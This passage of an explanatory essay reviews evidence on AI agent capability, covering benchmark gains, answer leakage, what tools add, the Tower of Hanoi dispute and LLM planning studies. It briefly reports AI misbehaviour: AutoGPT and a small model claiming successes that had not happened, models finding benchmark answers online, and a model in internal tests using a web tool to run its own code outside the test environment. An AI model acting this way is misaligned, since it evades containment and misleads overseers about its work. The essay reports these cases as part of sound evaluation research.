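The biggest gains came on longer tasks. Of the 42 tasks that Vals AI's breakdown puts at one to four hours of work, Opus 4.5 solved 40% and Opus 5 solved 90%. On tasks of under 15 minutes, the share solved rose from 88% to 98%. This is roughly what one would expect if newer models were better at staying on course, which GPT-4 did badly in AutoGPT, though the longer tasks also left more room for improvement.

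Running the loop has also become much cheaper. Opus 5 used an average of 1.09 million tokens per task, at a cost of $1.29. At the GPT-4 prices Xiao used, the same number of tokens would have cost more than $32, even if all were charged at the lower input rate.

### Could the answers have leaked?

The SWE-bench tasks and their original fixes come from public projects, so a model may have been trained on them and could be reproducing a known fix instead of working one out. In that case, a score of 97% would overstate how well the model handles new bugs.

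Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro score lower on newer tasks. Vals AI found that they scored 75.0% and 76.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-rebench, which uses different and more recent tasks, reports 57.6% and 56.5%. Leaked answers could explain some of the gap of 17 to 20 points, but so could harder tasks or a different setup, and the effects can't be separated using these scores alone.

Leakage explains the level of the scores more easily than their growth. The tasks date from 2023 or earlier, so their fixes were already public when Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leakage could explain the whole rise only if the later models had memorised far more of the same public material. Developers may have trained harder on these projects, but that would not explain the similar gains on command-line tasks and websites.

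Developers probably also train models on tasks very similar to the benchmark's, since bug fixes with tests are well suited to reinforcement learning. A model that has practised repairing Python projects may have improved less at other work than at the benchmark. But if that practice helps it fix new bugs, this would still support claim (a), that the model itself is more able.

Training also complicates the idea of a fixed harness. Guo and colleagues describe how behaviour such as planning, checking and recovering from errors increasingly comes from the model's training. AutoGPT's prompt required self-criticism at every step, but the Tom's Hardware reviewer found that it kept setting quality rules it didn't meet. Mini-SWE-agent can be so short because current models have already learned much of the behaviour that earlier developers tried to get from prompts and extra code.

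### A current model in an old-style harness

Running a current model in AutoGPT's original code would be a more direct test. The code is still available as "AutoGPT Classic", but nobody seems to have published such a run.

The nearest substitute is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on GAIA and on simulated customer service. For GAIA, the models ran in a ReAct-style loop with web browsing, code execution and file tools, similar to AutoGPT's. Newer models were substantially more accurate, so much of the improvement appeared even with a plain loop.

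Reliability, which the researchers measured separately, improved much less than accuracy. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that an agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency remained low even for the newest models. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could still change the outcome, although the latest models generally handled rewording somewhat better. Overall reliability rose moderately on customer service tasks and barely on GAIA.

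AutoGPT tended to report successes that had not happened, and the evidence on whether newer agents are better in this respect is mixed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. In recent models, average confidence matched the actual success rate much more closely than in older ones. But on GAIA, the newer models' confidence was no better than the older models' at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

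*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) tested agents on 150 workplace tasks in December 2025 to see why they fail. Weaker models still failed at basic tool use and planning, as GPT-4 had in AutoGPT. The strongest models mostly avoided those problems and failed on common-sense reasoning instead. The best, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

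## What can a model do with tools that it cannot do without them?

The comparisons so far kept the harness fixed and changed the model. To test claim (b), about what the harness adds, we need to compare the same model with and without tools. Tools can add almost nothing or account for all of the model's performance. They contribute at least five different things, and different tasks need different ones.

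### Five contributions

Some tools supply information that the model lacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's knowledge stops in June 2026. Without a search tool, it has no information about who won a match that August, and it cannot deduce what is in a company's private customer records.

A code interpreter lets a model compute exactly by running short programs that the model writes. A model can work through a long multiplication digit by digit, but one mistake makes the answer wrong. With an interpreter, it only has to write the right expression.

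Tools can also return feedback from the world, as the failing test did in the bill-splitting example. The ProgramBench benchmark relies heavily on such feedback. It gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation, and the agent has to write new source code that behaves the same way, without decompiling the original. The agent can run the original on an awkward input and compare the output with that of its own version, whereas with the documentation alone it would have to guess many of the details. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's reconstructions passed 87.6% of the hidden tests.

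Fourth, tools let a model store information outside its context window. An agent can write notes to a file and later read back only the part it needs. Even a small external record can help. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), models played a deduction game, some with a table that tracked which possibilities remained. The table reduced wrong deductions overall, although one of the two models, GPT-4o-mini, made them at about the same rate with or without it.

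Finally, tools let a model act outside the conversation, such as by sending an email or changing a file. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer, so a model that could only give advice would score zero. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with credit for partly completed tasks and 41.7% under strict scoring.

A patient person carrying out the model's requests by hand could replace some of these tools, but she could not do ten million calculations.

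### Why a tool makes new outputs reachable

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer a mathematical account of what tools add. A language model does not have one fixed response to a prompt *x*. It assigns a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) to each possible output *y*, where *y* is the whole trajectory, including any tool results. The model's support is the set of outputs that have some chance of occurring:

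supp(*p*) = { *y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) > 0 }

This definition is too generous to be much use by itself. Language models normally give every string of tokens some probability, however tiny, so almost anything is in the support. Lin and Xu therefore work with the empirical support, which contains only outputs whose probability reaches some threshold ε:

supp_ε(*p*) = { *y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ ε }

If ε is one in a million, an output outside the empirical support would turn up less than once in a million attempts on average.

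Suppose a user asks a model for a database record of 128 random bits, and nothing in the model's training or the prompt gives any hint of what they are. Without tools, the model has to guess, and its chance of being right is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

With a database tool, the model writes one call and the harness adds the record to the history. The model succeeds if it makes the right call and copies the result correctly, which we can suppose it does nine times out of ten.

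The proof uses an idealised version of this example, a "random oracle", which returns a random string of *m* bits for each new question and repeats the same string if asked again. For a correct trajectory *y*\* that contains such a string,

*p*(*y*\* without the tool) = *p*(*y*\* with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

When *m* is large enough, one can always choose a threshold between the two probabilities, such as one in a million in the database example. The trajectory is then in the empirical support of the model with the tool, but not in that of the model without it. The other half of the proof is that the model can still do everything it could do before it had the tool, because it can always ignore the tool and write plain text.

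This argument applies to facts that the model cannot derive, but not to calculations, which a model could in principle work through in text. Lin and Xu's second argument is about how many tokens an algorithm needs. They group all the trajectories that carry out the same algorithm, and count the algorithm as feasible under a budget of *B* tokens if at least one of those trajectories is possible and fits within the budget. The budget covers the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool.

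Checking every whole number up to ten million in text would take at least ten million short passages. A program that does this with a loop takes a few dozen tokens, and raising the limit to ten billion adds only a few more. A bigger context window lets a model work through larger problems in text, but it doesn't remove the program's advantage, because there is always a still larger problem for which only the program fits.

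### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that both systems use the same underlying model and that the tool is deterministic, although Lin and Xu argue informally that unreliable tools such as web search also qualify. It also assumes that the model with the tool has a reasonable chance of making the right call. If the model never queries the database, its chance of producing the record is as negligible as before, and the theorem does not establish how likely the model is to make that query.

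*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may not call a calculator, even for complex arithmetic, if its training never included calling one. To address this, the training procedure inserted a tool call at a plausible point when all of a model's attempts at a problem had failed. It then let the model continue from there and reinforced the new attempt if it did better.

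Having a tool may also make a model fail at some problems it could solve without one. The model could ignore the tool, but it may call it when it would have done better to keep reasoning in text. Lin and Xu found a few cases consistent with this. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems with Python, then gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. It solved 82.0% of them at least once, compared with 68.4% for a text-only model. It solved 15.4% of the problems that the text-only model missed, as a share of all 512, and missed 1.8% that the text-only model solved. The text-only model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, without the extra training, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than from Python.

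The argument about token budgets has two limits. First, it assumes that a model working in text would follow the same algorithm as the program, but the model may know a shorter one. A loop takes ten million steps to add up the whole numbers from one to ten million, while the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. Second, a program saves tokens only if its data and results can stay outside the context window. One of Lin and Xu's examples solves a system of 1,000 linear equations with a single command, but the system's million coefficients must already be in a file for the command to use few tokens.

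### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about models and tools concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The solution is recursive. To move *n* disks, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves in all. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, the estimate that Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, uses, writing them out takes about 328,000 tokens. A program that produces the same list is much shorter:

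```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, end):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, end, spare)
        print(start, "->", end)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, end)

hanoi(15, "A", "B", "C")
```

If the harness runs this and saves the moves to a file, the model has solved the puzzle for roughly a hundred tokens. (If the harness returns the whole list to the history instead, most of the saving disappears.)

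*The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study published in June 2025 (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al.), tested reasoning models without tools on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, attempted puzzles of increasing size, with 25 samples per size and a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, which need 255 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left.

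Even when the prompt included the algorithm, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that they had trouble carrying out a long procedure accurately, whether or not they knew it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle before its first mistake, but made one within 50 moves on the twelve-disk puzzle.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was solving the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle correctly until move 23, when it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made 40 more invalid moves and then wrote that all the disks had arrived, although it had made only 63 moves and the puzzle needs 127. A tool that kept track of the disks would have rejected move 23.

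In a reply to Apple that he wrote largely with Claude Opus, Lawsen argues that the study measured how much text the models would write out. Models sometimes stopped after writing that the pattern was clear. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, they answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. He also found that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, have no solution, so the models could not have passed them.

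The river-crossing objection is correct and fairly damaging to that part of the study. The argument about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the twelve-disk solution, and the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. His experiment also asked the models to answer with a program, which changed the form of the answer but did not give them a tool. The recursive program is a textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it.

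*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) provided a better test of the length explanation. It asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns with a shared memory, they began to have trouble at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress. By contrast, the model reliably handled solvable river-crossing puzzles with 100 pairs of people.

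The turn-taking experiment had a loop and a memory but no tool to compute the moves or check whether they led toward a solution, and the loop alone did not help. The choice of tool also matters. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models to use an external memory on small problems, then tested them on larger ones. With this memory, the models could work through logic circuits of 1,000 nodes, but they made more limited progress on larger Hanoi puzzles, where they still had to write out every move.

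All of these models are more than a year old, so their exact breaking points are weak evidence about current ones. The dispute still illustrates the difference between claims (a) and (b). Apple's results are evidence that those models were poor at carrying out long procedures in text, while Lawsen's are evidence that they could write the procedure down. Together, the results imply that the same models should have solved the fifteen-disk puzzle easily with a code interpreter.

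### Scores with and without tools

For current models, the most direct evidence comes from developers that run the same test with and without tools. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 specialist questions, chosen to be hard for experts and difficult to answer with a quick web search. Anthropic ran it twice, and in one run it let the models search the web, open pages and run code. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page about the benchmark, gives the company's scores for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *HLE With Tools*, a listing of published results, gives the Chinese company DeepSeek's scores for its own model.

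| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |

Fable 5.1 answered about 100 more of the 2,500 questions correctly with tools than without them, or roughly a tenth of those it had missed. This is a smaller gain than one might expect from access to the whole web, partly because the question writers tried to choose questions that searching would not answer.

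DeepSeek's model gained four times as much, and with tools it nearly matched Fable 5.1 without them. One explanation is that tools partly make up for missing knowledge or reasoning, so weaker models have more to gain. The Claude scores fit this too, since Fable 5.1 beat Mythos Preview by about four points without tools and by almost nothing with them. But the comparisons are loose, because DeepSeek did not describe its tools in detail and Anthropic allowed Mythos Preview three times as many tokens as the later models in the run with tools. Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest model in its line, since Anthropic announced its successor in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

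Web access also means a model may find the exam answers online, much as coding agents sometimes find published fixes for benchmark bugs. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model review the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up. It also had to restrict the tool for opening web pages because, in internal tests, a model could use it to send its own code to public web services, which would run the code outside the test environment.

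The gain was even smaller on research mathematics. On ArXivMath, which takes its questions from recent papers, Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards) scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. The model attempted each of the 49 problems four times in each condition, so tools added five correct answers out of 196, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the papers may also have been in the model's training data.

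These numbers measure what tools add on particular sets of questions, so they don't show the value of tools in general. On a test of questions about a private database, the gain would be close to 100 points.

### When tools add little or do harm

A model can call a tool without using the result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that can use tools to inspect an image while they reason about it. It intervened on the models' tool use to test whether the returned evidence affected their answers, and for many calls it did not. In other cases, the model used the evidence but had planned its calls badly. The improvement in average scores came largely from a minority of cases in which the model used the tools well, so a benchmark average can make tool use look more widely effective than it is.

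Tools can also narrow a model's reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that a code interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points but often made the reasoning behind those answers shallower. The models concentrated on whatever the interpreter could compute, and their reasoning became less coherent as they called the interpreter more often. This may be a good trade for someone who only needs the number, but it is a worse one for writing a proof, because checking many cases with a program does not show that a statement holds in every case.

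Models can also fail when they lack the right tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested models on tasks for which they had no tool, or only an irrelevant one. It reports that training models to reason better increased "tool hallucination", such as calling a tool that does not exist.

Calling a useful tool more often does not necessarily help. When Lin and Xu adjusted their training to reward early use of Python, the average rose from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per problem, and the first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. Accuracy on a set of competition problems stayed about the same.

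### Does a calculator make its user smarter?

A sceptic can accept all of these gains and still doubt that they amount to much. A person with a calculator can multiply eight-digit numbers but understands no more mathematics than before, and loses the ability without the calculator. If an agent's extra abilities are really those of a database and a Python interpreter, which existed long before language models, then giving the model these tools has not made it more capable.

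This is right about claim (a), because connecting a tool does not change the model. But a calculator computes only what someone types into it, and working out what to type can be the difficult part.

One of the problems in Lin and Xu's experiment concerns a polygon inside a circle, with *m* sides of one length and *n* sides of another. It asks for how many pairs (*m*, *n*), each up to 100, such a polygon can exist. No calculator has a button for this. The model first turned the geometry into an equation in a single unknown, *x*:

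*m* arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program to look for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs, and the program counted 940. Python ran the search, which would have been impractical by hand, but the model had to find the equation and recognize that a search would answer the question.

Lin and Xu also tested the objection more systematically. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each competition problem could be solved by standard computation. Python helped most with the problems that were easiest to program, but even on the most abstract ones, the model with Python solved about 9 percentage points more within 256 attempts than the model without it. Some of that gain may come from its extra training, but it suggests that the interpreter helped with more than arithmetic. The model sometimes used it to test a conjecture on a few examples before attempting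 a proof.

"Tools Are All You Need", an essay in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), takes this idea further, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. It argues that language models already do the first kind and external reasoning tools could do the second, so the two together would be enough for true artificial intelligence. Even on this view, the model itself must be taught to recognise which kind of problem it is facing. The essay predates most reasoning models, which now do much slow, deliberate work in text. The small gains on ArXivMath suggest that these models need outside help with such work less often than the essay implies.

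The ability to choose tools well is part of the model, and training can improve it. Yue and colleagues trained a model to sort numbers it could not see. It could only ask which of two items was larger, or swap them. After training, it sorted lists of four with perfect accuracy, using an efficient procedure it had found itself. Comparing and swapping are about the simplest tools possible, so nearly all of the skill was in deciding which items to compare next. Whether such training creates a new ability or brings out one the model already had is a separate question.

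The evidence that models check their tools' results is weaker. In the polygon problem, the program looked for a solution in an interval by testing whether the side of the equation that was larger at one end was smaller at the other. This method can miss solutions, but the model immediately accepted the count of 940.

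## Do agents plan, and does planning help?

An agent that chooses a good tool call has decided only its next step. In some tasks an early step makes later ones possible or impossible, so it can help to work out the whole sequence in advance. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, have defined this problem exactly, and software can check whether a system has solved it.

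### Planning in the classical sense

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) represents a classical planning task as ⟨*S*, *A*, *γ*, *s*₀, *G*⟩. *S* is the set of possible states, *A* the set of actions, *s*₀ the starting state, and *G* the set of states that satisfy the goal. The function *γ* gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and is undefined if the conditions required for the action, called its preconditions, do not hold. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ is valid if, starting from *s*₀, each action is possible when its turn comes and the last state is in *G*.

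*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a small example with four blocks, here called A to D. A is on B, B is on C, and D stands alone on the table. The goal is to have D on C and A on B. A hand can hold one block at a time, and it can lift a block only if it is empty and nothing is on top of that block. The shortest plan has eight actions:

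```
lift A off B            (A was already where the goal wants it)
put A on the table
lift B off C
put B on the table
lift D off the table
put D on C
lift A off the table
put A on B
```

Half of the goal is true at the start, but that half has to be undone before the other can be achieved. A system that always took the step that made the most immediate progress would get stuck. A classical planner avoids this by searching through sequences of actions. The number of possible arrangements grows quickly, from 73 with four blocks to about 59 million with ten, so planners estimate the distance to the goal to decide which sequences to explore.

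A to-do list is a much looser kind of plan, because writing one doesn't ensure that its items are possible or compatible. For this problem, an agent might write a sensible-looking list such as "1. Put A on B (done). 2. Put D on C," in which carrying out the second item undoes the first.

An agent that chooses one step at a time might still solve the blocks puzzle, because it sees the blocks after every move and can undo a mistake. In Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, a single wrong push can make the goal unreachable. Coding is usually more like the blocks puzzle because an agent can reverse a bad edit, while sending an email is more like Sokoban because it generally can't be undone.

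### The case that language models cannot plan

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues have argued for years that language models cannot plan in this sense. Their benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), tests models on planning problems, including block-stacking ones, and on related skills such as reasoning about the effects of actions. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model, did poorly even though the problems had at most five blocks and most needed no more than eight actions. People found the shortest plan 70% of the time in a preliminary comparison. GPT-4, which the researchers later added to *PlanBench*, still fell short on most of the block-stacking tests.

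Their most striking evidence comes from renaming the terms in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. "Mystery Blocksworld" keeps the same rules but uses misleading words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. Another version uses random strings. A classical planner works equally well on all three versions because it uses only the rules. Language models that predate reasoning models solved a few percent of the Mystery problems at best, and none of the randomised ones. Kambhampati's group takes this as a sign that the models were drawing on familiar text about stacking blocks instead of working out what the rules allow.

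This is good evidence that those models depended on familiar wording, but weaker evidence that they could not plan at all, since people would also find the puzzle harder if every action had a misleading name.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that the model suggest a plan and external software check it against the exact rules. If the plan is invalid, the model can try again. The checker never accepts an invalid plan, so any plan the system returns is valid, even if the model is unreliable. A coding agent that reruns the tests after each edit works similarly, but its guarantee is weaker because tests check only the cases that someone thought to include.

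### What reasoning models changed

In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary block problems, 52.8% of the Mystery versions and 37.3% of the randomised ones. Its accuracy fell quickly on a set of 110 harder problems. It was also slow, taking an average of 111 seconds per randomised problem according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) (LRMs are "large reasoning models"). Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

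Newer models have done much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The tasks included stacking up to 477 blocks, running an elevator and playing Sokoban. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and software checked every plan. The classical planners had up to 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

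| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner, 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, solved only 14 fewer problems when everything was given a random name. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzle anyway, for instance by noticing that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban, but only in four of the eight domains. In the other four, it solved 141 problems with ordinary names and 134 with random ones, so recognition cannot explain most of its success.

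It is less clear whether the model searches for plans the way a classical planner does. On the block problems, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This strategy always works and needs almost no search, but it can take more moves than necessary. Gemini did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In the Rovers domain, where several vehicles share the work of collecting samples and taking photographs, it solved 16 problems and LAMA solved 34. The models also used far more computing power than the classical planners. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

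A general-purpose model with no tools produced valid plans of more than 200 steps and solved more problems than a competition-winning planner. The best language models can now plan, though it was reasonable to say that GPT-4 could not.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some parts of planning have improved more than others. The researchers gave 11 small open models 1,040 questions about planning problems. Models that were larger or reasoned for longer were better at checking whether an action is possible and what it would change. They were hardly any better at judging whether a state can ever be reached, or at finding "landmarks", facts that must become true at some point in every valid plan. (In the block example, one landmark is that nothing is on top of C.) The researchers also gave the models files for recording unexplored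 states and dead ends, as a search program would. Eight models could use this setup, and seven of them were no more accurate than with ordinary reasoning. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the much larger models that Corrêa and colleagues tested.

### Planning first or acting step by step

A model that can write a valid plan may not produce one when it works as an agent. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested models both ways on 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. In one condition, the model read the description and wrote a complete plan. In the other, it acted through tool calls, and any impossible action ended the run. GPT-4o solved up to 77.5% of the 40 solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan, but at most 40% when it acted step by step. The other three models also did worse as agents.

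An agent in this test could always have matched the plan-first score by requesting the full description with four tool calls, working out a complete plan in text, and then carrying it out within the limit on calls. Instead, the agents committed to one action at a time. They checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. Under both approaches, the models rarely recognised tasks with no solution, noticing the problem in 32 of 360 attempts.

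The four models, two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are fairly old and are not reasoning models. The rule that one impossible action ends the run also favours planning ahead, as the researchers acknowledge. Most coding agents would instead get an error message and another try.

### The GAIA harness study

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested planning stages on a more ordinary kind of work, the questions about web pages and files on which AutoGPT scored 5% in 2023. Starace registered the predictions and the main analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable comparisons afterwards. (The write-up lists where the study departed from that plan.)

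The study compared three harnesses. The baseline was a standard ReAct loop. In the "planner-then-executor" harness, the model first wrote a plan without access to tools, then received the plan in a fresh prompt to carry out. In the "planner-actor-rater" harness, a planner divided up the task, an actor did the parts, and a rater reviewed progress and either requested changes or declared the task finished. Each of five models attempted 139 questions from the two easier levels of GAIA three times in each harness. Of the 6,255 intended runs, 5,907 finished.

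The choice of harness made a large difference on the harder of the two levels. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness. The right-hand column leaves out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service.

| Model | Gap with failed runs counted as wrong | Gap without the faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
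| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. Starace had expected the strongest models to depend least on the harness. That was true of the Claude models on the easier questions once the faulty runs were excluded, but Opus had the widest gap of all on the harder ones.

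Planning first did not help every model. With the planner-then-executor design, Haiku answered 22.6% of the easier questions correctly, about 23 points below its score with its best harness. Gemini got its best result on the harder questions, 86.0%, with the same design. At $0.23 per correct answer, this was also the cheapest of the 15 combinations of model and harness on those questions. Across the five models, planner-then-executor averaged 6.4 tool calls per harder question, compared with 22 for ReAct.

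Starace also predicted that planning first would be especially useful for questions with attached documents, because the model could work out the order of operations before it opened anything. To test this, Starace calculated:

(planner-then-executor score − ReAct score, on document questions) − (the same difference on all other questions)

A clearly positive result would support the prediction. Across ten combinations of model and level, one result was clearly positive, four were clearly negative and five were uncertain. The positive result disappeared when Starace left out the faulty runs.

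The prediction failed, but the test was weak. It used only 16 document questions. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all of the harder ones correctly in the ReAct loop, so planning could not have raised their scores on those. Haiku did so badly on documents that its results provide little evidence about planning.

The two planning harnesses had the same tools, but the ReAct harness had an interactive web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The study therefore has no clean comparison between planning and not planning, and some of Opus's 28 points may come from better web access.

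The provider fault makes the result less certain still. It mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two planning harnesses, and occurred when a tool for fetching web pages returned an error. If those runs tended to involve harder questions, excluding them would overstate the planning harnesses' scores. Counting them all as wrong would bias the scores downward, so the fair figure for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

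Finally, Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, so a separate planning stage could have supplied thinking that the model would normally do itself. The results show that a harness can change a score a great deal, but they are not a good guide to what a planning stage adds to a reasoning model.

### Adding a plan to a coding agent

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, made the cleaner comparison because they turned only planning on or off and kept the tools, the loop and the way history was handled the same. With planning on, the harness prompted the model for a plan before its first action, gave it a tool for updating the plan, and included the current plan in every later request. The table gives the results on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

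| Model | Solved without plan | Solved with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Planning raised the weakest model's score by 11.6 points, the only statistically significant change in accuracy. For the two strongest models, it reduced the cost by about 30% and left accuracy almost the same. Results were broadly similar on 89 command-line tasks, where the weakest model gained 4.5 points and the strongest two lost slightly.

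The trajectories suggest why. Without a plan, the weakest model gave up early, and 69% of its runs ended before it had edited anything. With a plan, this fell to 28%. The strongest models kept checking their work after they had made the fix, and the plan cut the median run of the largest Nemotron model from 108 turns to 74. In both cases the plan seems to have helped the model judge when to stop, which is useful but has little to do with searching for a valid sequence of actions.

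Planning helped the weakest model here, but Haiku did badly with a planner-then-executor setup in Starace's study. This may be because Haiku had to write its plan before seeing anything, while the coding agents could revise theirs as they learned more. The tasks were also very different.

Fan and colleagues tested only one kind of planning tool, ran each task once per setting, and drew three of their four models from the same family. But Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Beyond the Model*, which added a to-do list to mini-SWE-agent for the 200 program-rebuilding tasks of ProgramBench. Two strong open models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, improved only slightly with the list. They gained more from dedicated tools for reading, editing and finding files, which added 4.6 and 3.5 points. The list helped little even though both models ran without extended reasoning and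 so had no long private reasoning to rely on instead.

### Do agents follow their plans?

A plan can also fail to help because the agent doesn't follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then gave the plan to an ordinary ReAct loop. In household games, bug fixing and one of two sets of web tasks, the agents carried out the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On the other set, WebArena, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents usually followed longer plans less often. These figures are rough because the software that matched actions to plan steps agreed only modestly with human judges, and the judges agreed just as modestly with each other.

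The plan made little difference to success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 44% of the household games without a plan and 48% with one. On bug fixes, its score fell from 38% to 36%. Oota and colleagues then wrote separate programs to enforce different kinds of plan. One program divided each task into subgoals and gave them to the model in order. With this program, the same model completed 84% of the household games and 44% of the bug fixes.

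A program that tried several complete plans and picked the best result solved 92% of the games. Much of that advantage probably comes from the extra attempts, since the subgoal program solved 96% when given three tries. The subgoal program's own gain is stronger evidence that planning helps, but it comes partly from the added code, which took some control away from the model.

An agent should not always follow its plan, either. It should change the plan when it learns something unexpected, and METR has seen an agent stick to a poor one. Oota and colleagues had another model grade the plans for the household games, and the grades barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded.

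### Has planning moved into the model?

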